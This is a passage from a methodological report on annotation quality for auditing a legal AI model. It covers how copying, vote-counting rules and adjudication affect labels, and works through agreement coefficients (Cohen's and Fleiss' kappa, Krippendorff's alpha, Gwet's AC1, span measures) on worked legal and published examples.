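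A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that any two people who label independently agree on a share $a$ of the phrases, and that each annotator accepts the lead's label without further thought with probability $c$. Two annotators then agree on a share

$$A = a + c^2(1 - a)$$

because with probability $c^2$ both accept the same label, and otherwise they agree at the usual rate. If $a$ is 70% and each accepts the lead's label 80% of the time, agreement rises to 89%. The extra 19 points come entirely from copying and add no evidence that the labels are right.

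The table gives the kappa values that *Pushback in a Haystack* reports. The last column compares the two speakers with Gemini 3.5 Flash, a language model that labelled the same text.

| Language | Starting labels from the lead annotator | Two native speakers | Speakers and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | no | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| German | yes | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Chinese | yes | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Hindi | yes | 0.87 | 0.75 |
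| Yoruba | yes | 0.89 | 0.67 |

For Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, the speakers agreed with each other more than the English pair did, but agreed less with the model. Copying would produce this pattern, but so could differences in the languages, texts and people, and the model may be worse at Yoruba. German doesn't fit the pattern, and the annotators did overrule the lead. For instance, both German speakers rejected the label of praise for words meaning "vivid" and "practical".

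An auditor who has to use starting labels can measure how much they influence annotators by hiding them from a random half of the annotators and comparing how often each half agrees with the lead. The auditor can also put a few deliberate mistakes among the starting labels and count how many the annotators leave uncorrected. For a legal audit, using no starting labels is safer, and with only ten phrases per case, labeling from scratch takes little work.

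### Counting votes

In the legal audit, 16 annotators voted among three labels, and the majority label won. The audit's account of the voting gives no rule for ties, or for a label that comes first with less than half of the votes. The missing rules made no difference in the published cases, where every majority was large, but they could matter in contested ones. If each annotator is equally likely to choose either of two labels, 16 annotators will tie on 19.6% of phrases. The tie rate falls to 14.2% if one label has a 60% chance of being chosen, and to 0.6% if it has an 80% chance.

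An odd number of annotators can still tie when there are three labels. Three people can each choose a different label, and seven can split 3–3–1.

A label can also get the most votes even though most annotators disagree with it. Suppose six annotators label a phrase relevant, five irrelevant and five forbidden. Relevant has the most votes, although ten of the 16 annotators think the phrase is not a proper ground for the verdict. The auditor can avoid this by counting votes in the order of the guideline's steps. The first count compares relevant with the other two labels combined, and relevant loses six to ten. The second count compares irrelevant with forbidden, which tie in this example.

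A workable rule is to accept a label only if it wins more than half of the votes in each count, and to discuss any phrase without such a label. If discussion doesn't settle the disagreement, the auditor should report the reliable ratio under both labels, as for an unsure phrase, rather than choose one by coin toss or software default. The auditor has to write this rule down before labelling starts, because afterwards it is easy to prefer whichever rule supports the expected finding.

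### Discussion and adjudication

Chen, Parker and colleagues prefer to have the experts reconcile their labels rather than take a majority vote, because a vote doesn't record why people disagreed. In the 13–3 vote on "hit", the three dissenters may have misread the text and thought that Andy had hit Charlie, which a short conversation would have settled. Or they may have thought that Andy was legally responsible for what Bob did, a point that the other 13 might have missed.

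Discussing every phrase would waste the lawyers' time. In the three published cases, at least one of the 16 annotators dissented on nine of the 30 phrases. Three annotators chosen at random would have disagreed on about 11% of the phrases. At that rate, about 86 of the 800 phrases in the 80 clear cases proposed earlier would need discussion. Many more phrases would need discussion in the contested cases, which should get most of the discussion time.

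In a discussion, people may give way to whoever is more senior or argues longest. A law student who disagrees with a criminal judge with ten years' experience may drop a good point. The auditor can reduce this pressure by having everyone write down their reasons beforehand, letting junior members speak first and ending with a private second vote. The auditor can then compare the two votes to see who changed their mind. If nearly every change is towards the most senior person's view, the labels are in effect one expert's.

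Chen, Parker and colleagues send the remaining disputes to a neutral expert, whom the team appoints in advance so that the more persistent debater does not win simply by persisting. Having one expert decide is quick and produces consistent labels, but the labels also reflect that expert's habits. The adjudicator should therefore not be one of the researchers, who know what they hope the audit will find, or one of the two lawyers who picked the phrases.

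The adjudicator also should not know who gave which label. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a study of AI agents that write software and check it on screen, a second reviewer relabeled 32 of the agents' runs. The two reviewers differed on 110 entries, and adjudication changed the first reviewer's entry in 17 of them. The first reviewer may have usually been right, or the adjudicator may have treated the first set as the default and looked for reasons to change it. Either could produce a similar result.

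If the adjudicator reviews only the disputed phrases, mistakes that all the annotators share will be missed. To look for them, the auditor can mix in a random sample of phrases on which everyone agreed, without telling the adjudicator which ones they are. Fifty would be enough to notice a common error. If the adjudicator rejects the agreed label for five of the fifty, the guideline probably has a fault that voting would not have revealed.

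*Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards for Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Krause et al., 2018) gives some support for careful adjudication. The study graded photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, and compared majority decisions by ophthalmologists with grades that retinal specialists had settled through discussion. The majority decisions missed some small signs of disease that the specialists caught. But the specialists also had more relevant training, so the comparison does not show how much the discussion contributed. The result also may not carry over to labeling phrases, because the ophthalmologists missed visible damage, whereas a lawyer who labels a quarrel irrelevant has seen it and judged that it doesn't matter.

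### Weighting annotators by accuracy

A majority vote treats all annotators as equally reliable. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate each person's reliability without knowing the correct labels. Their model gives annotator $j$ a table of probabilities $\pi^{(j)}_{kl}$, the chance that this person chooses label $l$ when the true label is $k$. If $p_k$ is the overall frequency of label $k$ and $l_{ij}$ is the label that annotator $j$ gave to phrase $i$, the probability that the phrase's true label is $k$ is

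$$P(t_i = k \mid \text{votes}) \propto p_k \prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{k\,l_{ij}}$$

The calculation can start by treating the majority labels as provisionally correct. It then estimates each annotator's table from those labels, uses the tables to recalculate the labels, and repeats these two steps until the estimates stabilize.

In an invented example, every phrase is either irrelevant or forbidden, and three quarters are irrelevant. Anna correctly labels 90% of the forbidden phrases, while Ben and Carla each correctly label only half. Each of the three wrongly labels 2% of the irrelevant phrases forbidden. If Anna votes forbidden and the other two vote irrelevant, the weight for forbidden is $0.25 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.056$, and the weight for irrelevant is $0.75 \times 0.02 \times 0.98 \times 0.98 = 0.014$. The model therefore labels the phrase forbidden, with a probability of about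 80%, although the majority voted irrelevant.

This suits an audit in which some annotators are likely to overlook forbidden phrases. But the model estimates each annotator's accuracy only from how their votes agree with the others. If most of the panel shares a mistake, the model will underestimate the accuracy of the one lawyer who is right and give that lawyer's votes less weight. The model also assumes that errors are independent once the true label is fixed, and that every phrase has a single true label, which is false for contested cases.

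Forbidden phrases are also scarce. At the rate in the published cases, an annotator who labels 32 cases would see about 43 forbidden phrases, which is enough for only a rough estimate of how many that person misses. The auditor should use the model to find phrases where its weighted result differs from the majority label, and send those to discussion with the rest.

### Keeping the votes

All these comparisons need the original votes. For *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* (2026), two nurses and two neurologists reviewed clinical notes as a single group, without a written guideline, and settled each label by consensus. The researchers could not calculate agreement because they had no separate labels to compare. They recommend a written guideline and independent labelling by two people, which would have taken little extra work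 at the start but could not be added later.

For each vote, the auditor should record the annotator's code, the label, the reason, the date and the guideline version. Votes cast after a discussion should go in a new column so they do not overwrite the first ones. The auditor should also record what each annotator had already seen, so that readers can judge how independent the labels were. *CUA-SWE*, for example, discloses that its second reviewer had read earlier summaries and some sample cases, but not the first reviewer's new labels.

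## Calculating agreement

Chen and colleagues publish the 16 annotators' votes for three cases: the axe and shovel case, the single-punch case and the street robbery. They report no measure of agreement, so the agreement figures below for these cases were calculated for this report. The figures describe three easy cases and don't measure agreement on the hundreds of others in the audit.

### Raw agreement

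Raw agreement is the share of pairs of annotators who give a phrase the same label, averaged over phrases. If $r$ annotators label each phrase, and $n_{ic}$ of them give phrase $i$ the label $c$, the agreement on that phrase is

$$P_i = \frac{1}{r(r-1)} \sum_{c} n_{ic}(n_{ic}-1)$$

Sixteen annotators form 120 pairs. On "had an argument", 3 annotators voted relevant and 13 irrelevant. So 3 pairs agree on relevant and 78 agree on irrelevant, and agreement on the phrase is 81/120, or 67.5%.

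| Phrase | Relevant | Irrelevant | Forbidden | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "morning" | 0 | 16 | 0 | 100% |
| "had an argument" | 3 | 13 | 0 | 67.5% |
| "chased" | 14 | 2 | 0 | 76.7% |
| "with an axe" | 15 | 1 | 0 | 87.5% |
| "bit" | 15 | 1 | 0 | 87.5% |
| "slightly injured" | 16 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| "hit" | 3 | 0 | 13 | 67.5% |
| "with a shovel" | 0 | 0 | 16 | 100% |
| "injuring" | 0 | 0 | 16 | 100% |
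| "death" | 1 | 0 | 15 | 87.5% |

The average of the last column is 87.4%, which is the raw agreement for the Andy and Bob case.

Some publications define raw agreement more strictly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines it as the fraction of items on which all annotators agree. The annotators were unanimous on four of these ten phrases, so raw agreement would be 40% by this definition. Unanimity becomes rarer as annotators are added, so a panel of 16 tends to score lower than a panel of three even if its members are equally consistent. Measuring agreement between pairs of annotators avoids this problem.

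### Correcting for chance

Two annotators who labelled phrases at random would still agree on some of them. Most agreement coefficients subtract an estimate $P_e$ of this chance agreement from the raw agreement $P_o$ and divide by the most that the annotators could have gained over chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level and negative for anything worse.

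The coefficients differ in how they estimate $P_e$. Cohen's kappa is for two annotators who label the same phrases. It multiplies their frequencies for each label and sums the products, $P_e = \sum_c p_{1c}\,p_{2c}$, where $p_{1c}$ and $p_{2c}$ are the shares of phrases to which the first and second annotators gave label $c$. Fleiss' kappa is for any fixed number of annotators per phrase. It pools all annotators' labels, $P_e = \sum_c \pi_c^2$, where $\pi_c$ is the share of all assigned labels that are $c$.

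In the Andy and Bob case, the annotators cast 160 votes: 67 for relevant, 33 for irrelevant and 60 for forbidden. The shares are 0.419, 0.206 and 0.375, and their squares add up to 0.359. Fleiss' kappa is therefore

$$\kappa = \frac{0.874 - 0.359}{1 - 0.359} = 0.80$$

In the single-punch case, the annotators disagreed on only three phrases. "Began to" had two votes for relevant and 14 for irrelevant, while the second mention of "anger" and "unwillingness" each had three for relevant and 13 for irrelevant. The annotators were unanimous on all ten phrases in the robbery case.

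| Case | Unanimous phrases | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andy and Bob | 4 of 10 | 0.874 | 0.359 | 0.80 |
| Single punch | 7 of 10 | 0.912 | 0.505 | 0.82 |
| Street robbery | 10 of 10 | 1.000 | 0.580 | 1.00 |
| All 30 phrases | 21 of 30 | 0.929 | 0.403 | 0.88 |

Raw agreement is almost four percentage points higher in the single-punch case than in the Andy and Bob case, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.02 higher. Nobody used the forbidden label in the single-punch case, and people agree by chance more often when they choose between two labels than among three.

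For the same reason, merging labels can lower kappa. If an auditor treats irrelevant and forbidden as one label in the Andy and Bob case, raw agreement stays at 0.874, because neither annotator marked a phrase irrelevant that the other marked forbidden. Chance agreement rises to 0.513, so kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.74. Kappas are comparable only between studies that offer annotators the same labels.

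### When some labels are missing

An audit that gives clear cases to three lawyers and contested cases to seven cannot use Fleiss' kappa across both groups, since that coefficient needs the same number of labels for every phrase. Krippendorff's alpha has no such requirement. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) calls it more powerful and versatile than Fleiss' kappa, partly because it can deal with missing annotations. It compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that chance would produce:

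$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}, \qquad D_o = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \sum_{c \neq k} \frac{n_{ic}\,n_{ik}}{r_i - 1}, \qquad D_e = \sum_{c \neq k} \frac{M_c\,M_k}{M(M-1)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the number of labels that phrase $i$ received, $M_c$ is the number of times annotators used label $c$, and $M$ is the total number of labels. A phrase with only one label is excluded because there is no other label to compare it with. When no labels are missing, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa. In the Andy and Bob case, alpha is 0.805 and kappa is 0.804.

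For two annotators with complete labels, alpha and Cohen's kappa are close but match only under special conditions, because Cohen's kappa keeps the annotators' label frequencies separate and alpha pools them. *Counting on Consensus* incorrectly describes them as mathematically equivalent in this case. Suppose one lawyer labels 20 of 100 phrases forbidden, and another labels only five of those 20 forbidden. Cohen's kappa is then 0.35 and alpha is 0.32. A report should name the coefficient it uses, because "agreement was 0.35" could refer to either.

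Alpha also gives more weight to phrases with more labels. If three people label each of 80 clear cases and seven people label each of 20 contested cases, the contested cases make up 20% of the phrases but 37% of the labels. A single alpha for the whole audit would therefore give the contested cases too much weight, so it is better to calculate one for each group.

In the agreement calculation, "unsure" should count as a fourth label rather than a missing one. Annotators choose it most often on difficult phrases, so leaving those votes out would hide that difficulty and raise the agreement score.

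### Rare labels

These coefficients are most problematic for forbidden phrases, because many cases contain few or none. Suppose two annotators label 100 phrases. Both mark the same phrase as forbidden, each marks four that the other does not, and neither marks the remaining 91. Their raw agreement is 92%.

Each annotator labels 5% of phrases forbidden, so chance agreement for Cohen's kappa is $0.05^2 + 0.95^2 = 0.905$. With observed agreement of 0.92, kappa is $(0.92 - 0.905)/(1 - 0.905)$, or 0.16. Almost all the agreement is on phrases that neither annotator labeled forbidden.

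Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, call this pattern a paradox and regard it as a bias in kappa. They favour Gwet's AC1, which has the same overall form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as

$$P_e = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{c=1}^{k} \pi_c(1-\pi_c)$$

where $k$ is the number of available labels. This quantity shrinks as one label becomes dominant. In the example it is $2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095$, and AC1 is $(0.92 - 0.095)/(1 - 0.095)$, or 0.91.

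One coefficient suggests that the annotators barely agree, and the other that they agree very well. Neither calculation is wrong, but an auditor who needs to know whether lawyers can recognise forbidden phrases should ask about that label directly. Agreement on a label is the chance that a second annotator chose it, given that the first did. For two annotators it is

$$A_c = \frac{2a}{2a + b_1 + b_2}$$

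where $a$ is the number of phrases that both gave the label, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the numbers that only one of them did. For forbidden phrases, this is $2/(2+4+4)$, or 20%. For all the other phrases it is 96%.

The table compares this example with two others. In the second row, one annotator marks five phrases as forbidden and the other marks none, just as the language model in the Italian study never chose "degraded". In the third row, the annotators disagree on eight phrases, as they do in the first row, but the forbidden label is common.

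| Marked forbidden by both / only the first / only the second / neither | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 | Agreement on forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 4 / 4 / 91 | 92% | 0.16 | 0.91 | 20% |
| 0 / 5 / 0 / 95 | 95% | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0% |
| 46 / 4 / 4 / 46 | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 92% |

Raw agreement and AC1 are highest in the second row, where the annotators never agree on a forbidden phrase. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025), a study of software that detects seizures in newborns, found the same problem with AC1 in simulations with strongly unequal classes. When every member of the rare class was misclassified, AC1 stayed above 90% but kappa fell to zero.

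Real annotations can also have high raw agreement but low chance-corrected agreement. In *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022), annotators marked details that software should remove from a text and labeled some of them confidential. Raw agreement on that label was 0.97, but kappa and alpha were both 0.30. The paper attributes the low values to the dominance of one label. This explains the gap but doesn't show how often two annotators picked out the same confidential details.

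An audit should therefore report agreement for each label separately. With $r$ annotators per phrase, the formula becomes

$$A_c = \frac{\sum_i n_{ic}(n_{ic}-1)}{\sum_i n_{ic}(r-1)}$$

In the Andy and Bob case, agreement is 94% for forbidden phrases, 85% for relevant ones and 80% for irrelevant ones. Over all 30 phrases, it is 94% for forbidden, 91% for relevant and 94% for irrelevant. The annotators recognised forbidden phrases consistently, but all four of those phrases come from one case and describe what Bob did, so these votes don't show how well the annotators would agree on a different kind of phrase, such as a former thief's record.

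The next table matches the coefficients to the design of an audit. Agreement on each label belongs beside all of them.

| Design of the audit | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Two annotators, both of whom label every phrase | Cohen's kappa |
| Three or more annotators, with the same number of labels for every phrase | Fleiss' kappa |
| Different numbers of labels per phrase, or gaps in the data | Krippendorff's alpha |
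| One label far more common than the rest | Kappa or alpha, with AC1 next to it |
| Annotators mark their own stretches of text | Overlap F1, unitized alpha or gamma |

### Two studies that report several coefficients

Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, studied implicatures, which are meanings that a speaker suggests without stating. Two linguists judged whether each proposed implicature was plausible, and whether a follow-up sentence correctly cancelled it. The researchers report three measures and publish the underlying counts:

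| Judgement | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | PABAK | Both found a fault | Only one found a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicature plausible | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 3 | 8 |
| Cancellation correct | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 2 | 6 |

Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) replaces kappa's estimate of chance agreement with a fixed 50% when there are two labels. It then equals $2P_o - 1$, where $P_o$ is raw agreement, so it adds no information beyond raw agreement. The useful comparison is between raw agreement and kappa.

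Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues attribute the low kappas to the imbalance between the labels. The counts support that explanation, but they also show a real disagreement. Agreement is $6/14$ (43%) on "implausible" and $4/10$ (40%) on "incorrect". The linguists' task was to find faulty items, and they often found different ones. The batch also included seven planted items with obvious faults, so all five shared findings could be planted ones. One of the linguists then checked the other five batches alone, and a second person would probably have flagged some different items in those.

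The plausibility counts reported in the paper add up to 54, but the stated batch size is 53. The difference is too small to affect these conclusions.

Ping, Yang and colleagues (2026) report raw agreement and AC1, but not kappa. Their system, GRADUS, writes practice tasks for AI agents, such as a customer's request to cancel a flight. Two annotators checked 137 difficult tasks in three domains, judging whether the reference outcome was correct, whether a real user might make the request, and whether the reference solution was too strict about the steps an agent had to take. AC1 for strictness was 0.73 in the airline domain, and Ping and colleagues call agreement on this question strong.

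The published percentages show that the two annotators never flagged the same airline solution as materially too strict. They gave 64 answers about 32 airline tasks, and seven of these answers called a solution materially too strict. They also disagreed about seven tasks, and each disagreement includes exactly one such answer, so the disagreements account for all seven.

The same reasoning applies to the other questions. In the next table, a fault is an answer of "no" or "cannot tell" about correctness, "contrived" about realism, or "materially over-specified" about strictness. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages, using Fleiss' kappa because the paper does not give each annotator's label frequencies.

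| Domain and question | Raw agreement | AC1 | Kappa | Agreement on faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, correctness | 81.2% | 0.79 | 0.16 | 25% |
| Airline, realism | 59.4% | 0.40 | −0.25 | 0% |
| Airline, strictness | 78.1% | 0.73 | −0.12 | 0% |
| In-car assistant, correctness | 96.2% | 0.96 | 0.78 | 80% |
| Retail, correctness | 100% | 1.00 | undefined | no faults found |

The AC1 values for correctness both look good, at 0.79 in the airline domain and 0.96 in the in-car domain. Kappa and agreement on faults show a much clearer difference between the two. The annotators found mostly the same faulty tasks for the in-car assistant but mostly different ones for the airline. The airline figures are imprecise because they depend on very few faults, but they do not support the claim of strong agreement about strictness.

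In the retail domain, both annotators marked every outcome as correct. Chance agreement is therefore 1, which makes kappa zero divided by zero, and so undefined. *ragR* (2026), a paper on software for evaluating question-answering systems, points out that AC1 remains defined in this case. AC1 gives a perfect score here, but that does not show whether the annotators would identify the same faulty retail tasks, because neither of them found any.

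Reporting several measures is good practice for this reason. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha because nearly every answer to some of its questions is "no". Including the full table of counts is even better, since readers can calculate any measure from it.

### When annotators mark their own phrases

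So far, every annotator has labelled the same list of phrases. An auditor might instead ask lawyers to highlight whatever they consider relevant or forbidden, or compare two lawyers' choices of the ten phrases. Kappa does not suit either task because it requires a count of the items that both annotators left unmarked. *Annotation of Emotion Carriers in Personal Narratives* (2020) notes that this count is not well defined when people select stretches of text. For example, "with a shovel" could count as one unmarked item, three, or part of a longer one.

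Overlap F1 treats one annotator's marks as predictions and the other's as correct answers, and it ignores text that neither marked. Its formula is the same as the one for agreement on a label. Suppose one lawyer marks "hit Charlie with a shovel" and another marks only "with a shovel". If the auditor requires identical boundaries, F1 is 0. If the auditor counts shared words, F1 is $2 \times 3/(5+3)$, or 0.75, because the first lawyer marked five words, the second marked three, and three are shared. The rule for partial overlap can therefore affect the score more than the annotators do, so the auditor should choose it beforehand.

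Some studies instead use the Jaccard index, the measure suggested earlier for comparing two lists of phrases (shared marks divided by distinct marks). It is lower than F1 unless agreement is perfect or absent. *ClaimPT* (2026), a dataset of claims in Portuguese news articles, reports 33.65% on the Jaccard index and 0.5036 on F1 for the same annotations. Either score can be computed from the other, because $F_1 = 2J/(1+J)$. The two lists of ten phrases with a 54% overlap would therefore have an F1 of 70%.

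F1 doesn't correct for chance, so people who highlight half of every document will get a fairly high score even if their judgments differ. Unitized alpha does correct for chance. Brena, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law*, calculate it separately for each label. They treat every character as inside or outside a marked passage and compare observed with expected disagreement, as ordinary alpha does. The same calculation on words instead of characters gives an alpha of about 0.73 for the two lawyers who marked the shovel in the 49-word case.

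In the study, two law students marked passages in US tax opinions and gave each passage one of five labels. The table shows their agreement on the ten opinions that both students marked independently. The F1 score in the last column is based on pairing passages with similar meanings, with credit for partial matches.

| Label | Unitized alpha | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Background facts | 0.88 | 0.79 |
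| Conclusion | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Rule | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Analysis | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Procedural history | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The average omits most of what an auditor would want to know, because agreement varied by label. The students agreed well on background facts, but much less on passages where the court applies the law to the facts. The two measures also rank the labels differently, with background facts highest on alpha and conclusions highest on F1.

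Brena and colleagues also let the students add conclusions the court had left unstated. In one version of the comparison, both students added a conclusion in two places, only one did in 21, and neither did in 40. Raw agreement was 0.67, but agreement on adding a conclusion was 0.16 and kappa was slightly below zero. The researchers report all of these figures and advise readers to treat the added conclusions as unreliable. An audit should do the same for a label with such results.

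Unitized alpha has several versions that measure different things. *Argument Mining Driven Analysis of Peer-Reviews* (2020) reports 0.568 for a version that accounts for the length of the overlap, and 0.861 on the same data for one that considers only whether overlapping passages have the same label. The annotators mostly agreed on how to label a passage, but less on where it began and ended. Boundaries also matter in a masking experiment because they determine which words the auditor removes.

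A third measure, gamma, searches for the best way to pair up the annotators' marks, scores each pair for differences in position and label, and compares the average difference with what chance would produce. In *From Multiple-Choice to Extractive QA* (2024), three annotators marked the answers to 50 questions and reached a gamma of 0.81. Gamma handles near misses well, but *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) notes that it is undefined if either annotator marks nothing, so the researchers had to skip those texts.

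An audit of forbidden phrases must not skip cases in which one lawyer finds a forbidden phrase and the other finds none, because these cases are evidence of serious disagreement. An auditor who uses gamma should report the number of such cases next to the gamma score.

### Estimating the uncertainty

A coefficient calculated from a sample of cases needs an interval around it, usually obtained by bootstrapping. The auditor draws 100 cases at random from an audit of 100, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. The auditor recalculates the coefficient for this sample and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

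Each draw has to take a whole case, with all its phrases and votes, because drawing individual phrases would wrongly treat them as independent. A lawyer who thinks that Andy and Bob acted together will probably change the labels of "hit", "with a shovel", "injuring" and "death" all at once. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to measuring the quality of medical data, lists independent observations among the requirements for Cohen's kappa.

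A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If $N$ phrases come in cases of $m$ phrases each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between phrases from the same case, they carry about as much information as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent phrases. With ten phrases per case and a modest correlation of 0.1, 1,000 phrases are worth about 526. An interval from resampled phrases would then need to be 38% wider.

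The three published cases are too few to give a useful confidence interval. Drawing three cases from them with replacement gives 27 possible samples, and Fleiss' kappa ranges from 0.80, when all three draws are the Andy and Bob case, to 1.00, when all three are the robbery. Eight of the 27 samples omit the Andy and Bob case and therefore have no forbidden phrases, so agreement on forbidden phrases cannot be calculated for them. The kappa of 0.88 describes agreement on all 30 published phrases but is a poor estimate of agreement in the rest of the audit.

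If an audit has separate groups of clear and contested cases, the auditor should resample within each group to keep their proportions fixed. Because only the cases are resampled, not the annotators, the interval describes how much these lawyers would agree on other cases. To see how much the result depends on any one annotator, the auditor can leave out each in turn and recalculate.

When annotators agree on every case, the number of cases is more informative than a resampled interval, because resampling cannot produce a disagreement that the sample lacks. For correctness in the retail domain, Ping and colleagues report an AC1 of 1.000 with a 95% interval from 1.000 to 1.000, but the domain had only 26 tasks. Even if the annotators disagreed on 10% of such tasks, a sample of 26 would contain no disagreement about 6% of the time.

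### Words for the numbers

Many papers translate coefficients into words. The most common scale comes from Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called kappas from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher ones "almost perfect". On this scale, the kappa of 0.80 for the Andy and Bob case is substantial and the 0.82 for the single-punch case is almost perfect, but changing one or two votes could reverse their order.

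Other publications use different thresholds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls values above 0.6 generally acceptable and values above 0.8 strong. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans of artificial joints, calls kappa and AC1 values of 0.80 or more excellent. *Counting on Consensus* notes that the thresholds are not universally accepted. They are conventions, and 0.80 has no special mathematical significance.

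Interpreting different agreement coefficients on the same scale is a mistake. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, two clinicians' diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, which Landis and Koch's scale classes as moderate and substantial agreement, respectively. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* therefore considers the scale inappropriate for AC1.

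The choice of phrases can also change the verbal label given to an audit's level of agreement. If the Andy and Bob case had ten more phrases as easy as "morning", all marked irrelevant by every annotator, kappa would rise from 0.80 to 0.89, even though the annotators would be no closer to agreement on "hit" or "had an argument".

A more meaningful standard is how well a second panel reproduces the first panel's labels. *Counting on Consensus* describes proposals to replace fixed thresholds with benchmarks based on replication, and to measure the reliability of combined labels instead of individual ones. Measuring combined labels suits the legal audit, which uses the majority's label. An auditor could give 20 of the cases to a second panel of lawyers with similar experience and report how often the two panels' majority labels match, separately for relevant, irrelevant and forbidden phrases.

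## What high or low agreement does and does not show

If a second panel of lawyers reproduces the first panel's labels, the labels are reliable, meaning that people with similar experience would give them again. The labels may still be invalid, because a phrase that every lawyer labels relevant can be an improper ground for the verdict. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue that annotation teams often treat agreement as evidence of validity. They reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Most of the ten had calculated agreement and tried to reach a high value. Several of them knew that high agreement did not make the labels correct, but felt that outsiders would not accept the labels without it.

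Perfectly consistent labels can still be mostly wrong. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) checked two older datasets that recorded whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. Those labels seem to have come from a keyword search of the court's conclusions. One dataset listed 3,549 training cases without a violation, but only 652 belonged in that category. Most of the others were inadmissible, and in some the court had found a violation but used wording that the search missed. Repeating the search would have produced the same labels, so it would not have revealed either mistake.

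### Where high agreement comes from

According to *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), high agreement indicates clear instructions and straightforward data. That is often true, but clear instructions can be wrong. If a guideline told annotators to label every weapon relevant, all 16 lawyers in the legal audit would label "with a shovel" relevant. Their perfect agreement would show only that they can follow the guideline, and a model that judged Andy by Bob's weapon would pass the audit.

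One researcher whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed had knowingly made a similar trade-off. Her team was marking gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, where people constantly interrupt one another, so the annotators could not agree whether to count an exchange once or three times. The team switched to longer units of text, expecting agreement to improve. But a remark about a woman's sexual behaviour that came up three times in one exchange now counted only once, although repetition may well affect a jury. The change made the labels easier to reproduce but worse at measuring what the team cared about.

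The way a team enters its labels can also produce agreement. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting AI systems that retrieve documents, publishes its annotators' labels for 34 fields, 15 of which have a nominal kappa of 1.00. According to the survey, the annotators filled in those 15 by consensus, so the figure is not an estimate of reliability. Kappa was 0.87 for the main field, where agreement was measured before disputes were settled. All 32 annotators had first scored at least 95% on a 100-item calibration test. Such a test is a sensible way to exclude careless people, but it also excludes anyone who consistently disagrees with the answer key.

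Agreement also depends on how difficult the question is. For *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark of faulty medical images, three experienced dermatologists looked for near-duplicate images and wrong diagnostic labels. Their alpha was about 0.91 for the duplicates but 0.42 for the wrong labels. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a panel that is reliable on "morning" will also be reliable on provocation.

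Language models can agree with each other because they make the same errors, as three did in the study of TED talks. Shared errors may also explain the agreement between models in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), which includes a study of seven human and machine raters. People agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.17, while two leading models from different companies reached 0.60. Every pair of models agreed more than any model did with a person.

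People may agree on a label for different reasons. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), annotators judged whether a statement followed from a text and then whether it followed from an image, and explained each answer. In 391 of the 850 pairs of explanations examined, the annotator kept the same label, but in 157 of those 391 (40%), the reason changed. The pairs came from items where the pattern of disagreement differed between text and image, so the share is probably lower elsewhere. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) notes that similar explanations can also lead to different labels. This is another reason to have lawyers name an element beside each relevant label.

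### Where low agreement comes from

A rare label can lower an agreement coefficient such as alpha even when annotators mostly agree. This happened in four datasets in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, which had raw agreement above 85% but alpha below 0.45. Once an auditor has checked each label separately and ruled this out, the next step is to find out why the annotators disagree.

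Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of trouble. The table applies them to the legal audit:

| Source | What it could look like in the audit | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A lawyer misreads the text and thinks that Andy held the shovel | Give feedback, retrain or replace the annotator |
| Ambiguity | The guideline doesn't say whether a quarrel is "closely related" to an assault | Rewrite the rule |
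| Impossibility | The text doesn't say whether Andy and Bob had agreed to attack Charlie | Add the missing fact from the court record, or drop the case |
| Subjectivity | Lawyers differ on how far a victim's occupation should matter | Refine the rule or the labels |
| Identity | An annotator has a chatbot choose the labels | Exclude those labels |

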